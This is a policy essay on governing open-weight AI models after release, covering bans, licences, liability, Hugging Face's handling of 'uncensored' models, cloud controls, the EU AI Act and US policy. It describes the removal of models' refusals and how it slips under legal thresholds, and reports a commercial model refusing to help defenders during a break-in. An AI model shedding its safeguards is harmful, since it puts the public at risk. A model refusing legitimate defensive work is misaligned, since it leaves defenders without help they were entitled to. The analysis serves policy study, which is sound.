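Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. That total covers every kind of violation, so it is a poor measure of how many dangerous people the company stopped. A ban is also a mild penalty for someone who can open another account. The developer's logs are a more serious threat to an offender because they may serve as evidence. Someone who uses a downloaded model leaves that evidence mainly on their own machine, which the police first have to find. The police can still follow payments, trace servers and wait for mistakes, as they have always done with people who misuse hacking tools.

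Developers often try to keep some control over users through the licence, which may forbid military or criminal use. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms have much effect in practice. They cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this. A licence can restrain a company that has a reputation and money to lose, but a developer can't enforce it against someone it can't identify.

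Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as more people handle the model. Suppose a company in one country publishes a model, a hobbyist in another removes its refusals, a website in a third hosts the result, and a criminal in a fourth uses it. Casper and colleagues warn that supply chains like this make it hard to determine who is accountable, and Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for such modifications as unsettled.

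Some legislators have proposed making developers liable for what people do with their models. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) argues that this would burden open developers much more, since anyone can alter their models to produce illegal material. This is a fair objection to automatic liability, but it applies less to a narrower rule under which liability depends on whether the developer tested for foreseeable changes, such as the removal of refusals, before publishing.

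Software law mostly places responsibility on whoever sells the finished product. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable if that software proves defective. This works well when a faulty component hurts the manufacturer's customers, but when a criminal misuses a model, there may be no manufacturer to hold liable.

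Researchers can sometimes tell which original model a modified copy came from, or hide a signature in the weights that survives some changes. Tse and colleagues consider these methods useful for investigations after an incident, although a determined person can defeat them. The methods also don't reveal who used the model, which is what investigators usually need to know.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

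After a developer publishes its weights, it depends on other companies for whatever control remains. Hugging Face has an unusual amount of that control because it hosts about 3 million open models. In September, Yildirim (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* that Nvidia had agreed to buy the site for $12.9 billion. By Nvidia's count, more than 200,000 companies rely on the site.

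Sites that distribute software have removed dangerous files for years. In September 2025 a self-copying program spread through npm by stealing programmers' passwords and inserting itself into their packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained the same code. Such removals are effective because most programmers fetch packages from the site each time they build something, and anyone who already has an infected copy wants to get rid of it.

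Hugging Face handles hidden malware in much the same way. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes a model that was falsely labeled as coming from the genetic testing company 23andMe and contained code that searched for cloud passwords. People had downloaded it thousands of times before Hugging Face deleted it after a warning. Hugging Face now scans files for malicious code and shows users the results before they download anything.

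Models stripped of their safeguards are a different problem, because their labels describe them accurately. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026, and many more remained in November, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The count relies on uploaders' labels, so it misses unlabelled models, and it does not show how many of the labelled ones are capable enough to be dangerous.

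Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October the site removed a model that its creator had openly marketed for offensive hacking. But it left up others by the same person and at least one that another uploader described as built for offensive hacking. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment.

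It is hard to draw a line between acceptable and harmful uses of tools that remove a model's refusals, even with good intentions. The developer of one such tool argues that it simply makes a model answer questions. Andrew Arditi, a researcher whose work helped establish the technique, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". Security staff have legitimate uses for a model that doesn't refuse.

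The closest precedent in software is therefore a published exploit, not an infected package. In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's working exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email servers while criminals were attacking thousands of those servers. Other researchers protested that the flaw already had a patch. GitHub then rewrote its rules to allow tools with both good and bad uses, while keeping the right to restrict them when they directly supported an ongoing attack. A comparable rule for models would at least be clearer than removing one model and leaving similar ones available, but it would apply only after an attack had begun.

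Taking down a model whose refusals have been removed can't stop a skilled attacker, who can strip the refusals from another. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but distinguishes what determined criminals can do for themselves from what a popular site offers everyone. The distinction matters most for the largest models, because removing their refusals takes expensive hardware. Deleting a copy achieves less when the model is small enough for someone to retrain in an evening.

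Tse and colleagues point out that people often upload modified copies of a model without the developer's original restrictions on use. To enforce those restrictions, a site has to recognize the modified file under a new name, possibly after somebody has compressed it or merged it with another model.

Cloud companies control the data-center chips that the largest models need. A cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they are renting, though it doesn't normally inspect what runs on them. It could check customers' identities before renting out enough hardware for a very large model, and cut off a customer after a credible report of abuse. This would probably deter some criminals, but others would use a stolen account or a less careful provider abroad, and somebody with a capable model on a laptop would not need a cloud company.

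### Law and official advice

The EU's AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, together with information about the model's design and use. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that restricts commercial use doesn't qualify.

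The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which the largest open models may well exceed. Developers of these models have to evaluate and attack them, report serious incidents and protect against theft, just as closed developers do. Exempting open models from documentation rules makes sense, since publishing a model already gives outsiders some of the information that regulators want. The duty to report incidents suits open developers less well, because they may never hear about an incident.

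The Act's powers also depend on developers having more control over a model than they keep after releasing its weights. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer of an open-weight model could comply by deleting its own download page, and every existing copy would keep working.

A person who modifies a model can become legally responsible for the new version if the change is large enough. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. Removing refusals takes far less than that, and the longest attack on the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues also used far less. So someone could make a model far more dangerous while staying well below the suggested threshold.

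American policy has so far favored monitoring open models over restricting them. In July 2024 NTIA advised the government not to restrict the weights of the models then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended collecting evidence about open models, comparing it with agreed warning signs, and being ready to act if those signs appeared.

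A government can follow only part of this advice. It can test what a published model can do, as CAISI has done with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but it can't observe how people use their downloaded copies. If tests show that a model is dangerous, that finding can inform decisions about the next release but comes too late to affect the current one. NTIA's approach therefore works much better when models are tested before publication. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 a few days before its weights came out, which left little time to act on the results.

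In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap and easy to adapt. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that the chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

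The chairs' concern resembles the trouble companies had in finding every copy of Log4j. The proposed rules could help with that problem because federal contractors have a strong reason to obey them, but they would not stop a criminal who downloads the same model. The chairs objected to who made the models and who depended on them, and their remedy would lead to the release of more open-weight models.

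### A lower threshold for open release

The November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI deals more directly with misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that the capability threshold for judging a model too dangerous to release should be lower when its weights are published than when it is offered through an API. After publication, filters and bans no longer reduce the risk, and the model becomes available to everyone at once, from ordinary users to well-funded teams.

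Under the framework, developers should judge a release by what a well-equipped attacker could turn the model into, where people will run it, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. They then place the model in one of three zones. A model in the green zone can go out with ordinary documentation and follow-up. Developers should release a yellow-zone model in stages, keep it behind an API for a time, or give access only to approved users. If the model is in the red zone, they should suspend the release.

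This reasoning is sound, and it carries more weight because Z.AI publishes some of the strongest open models. But Tse and colleagues give no number for how much more cautious an open developer should be. They leave it to an overall judgment, so two developers could test the same model and put it in different zones. They cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable channel, but the full weights were online after two weeks, and from then on the controls recommended for the yellow zone no longer applied. If Z.AI later decided that GLM-5.3 belonged in the red zone, it would have to rely on hosting sites and defenders, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

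### Would restrictions concentrate power?

When strong models are kept closed, the few companies that own them hold the power to withdraw them, monitor their use and ban users. Stanford HAI argued in 2023 that open models counter this concentration of power by giving smaller businesses a choice, and that licensing rules would burden open developers more than closed ones. It preferred to intervene closer to the harm, at what it called choke points downstream of the model.

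Anthropic's own disclosure gives the objection some support. The company banned the researchers in the toxin cases for using Claude from countries it does not serve, and it did not claim that they meant any harm. The restriction may be justified, but a private company made the decision. Defenders can lose access too. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), Hugging Face turned to an open model during the July break-in because a commercial model refused to help.

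Supporters of restriction can reply that they want to hold back only the few most capable models, so small businesses could still download nearly everything they use now. Publishing the weights also spreads the use of a model much more widely than the ability to make one, so people who rely on Kimi still depend on Moonshot's willingness to publish the next version. The open ecosystem is also concentrated, since Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy the main site for sharing open models, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that developers there won't have to use Nvidia's hardware.

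This reply answers the claim that any restriction would hand AI to a few firms. It is less convincing for the most capable models, which give their owners the most power. A government could reduce the problem by requiring closed developers to give qualified researchers and defenders access on published terms, with a way to appeal refusals. Without such a rule, restricting publication would leave those developers to decide who counts as legitimate.

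The other half of the objection is that publication would move abroad. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that a company can release, after minimal checks, a model that another company considers too dangerous to publish. Chinese developers already publish most of the strongest open models, so an American ban would mainly remove American alternatives. Attackers could still download the Chinese models, and so could the companies that worried the House chairs.

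That is a strong argument against a ban in one country, but it doesn't show that the releases are harmless. It makes agreement between countries more valuable, and Z.AI's part in writing the framework suggests that Western companies aren't the only ones cautious about open release. But the framework is voluntary, and a developer that follows it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Until there is an agreement, a country that restricts its own developers mostly just delays the point at which an open model from elsewhere catches up, probably by months.
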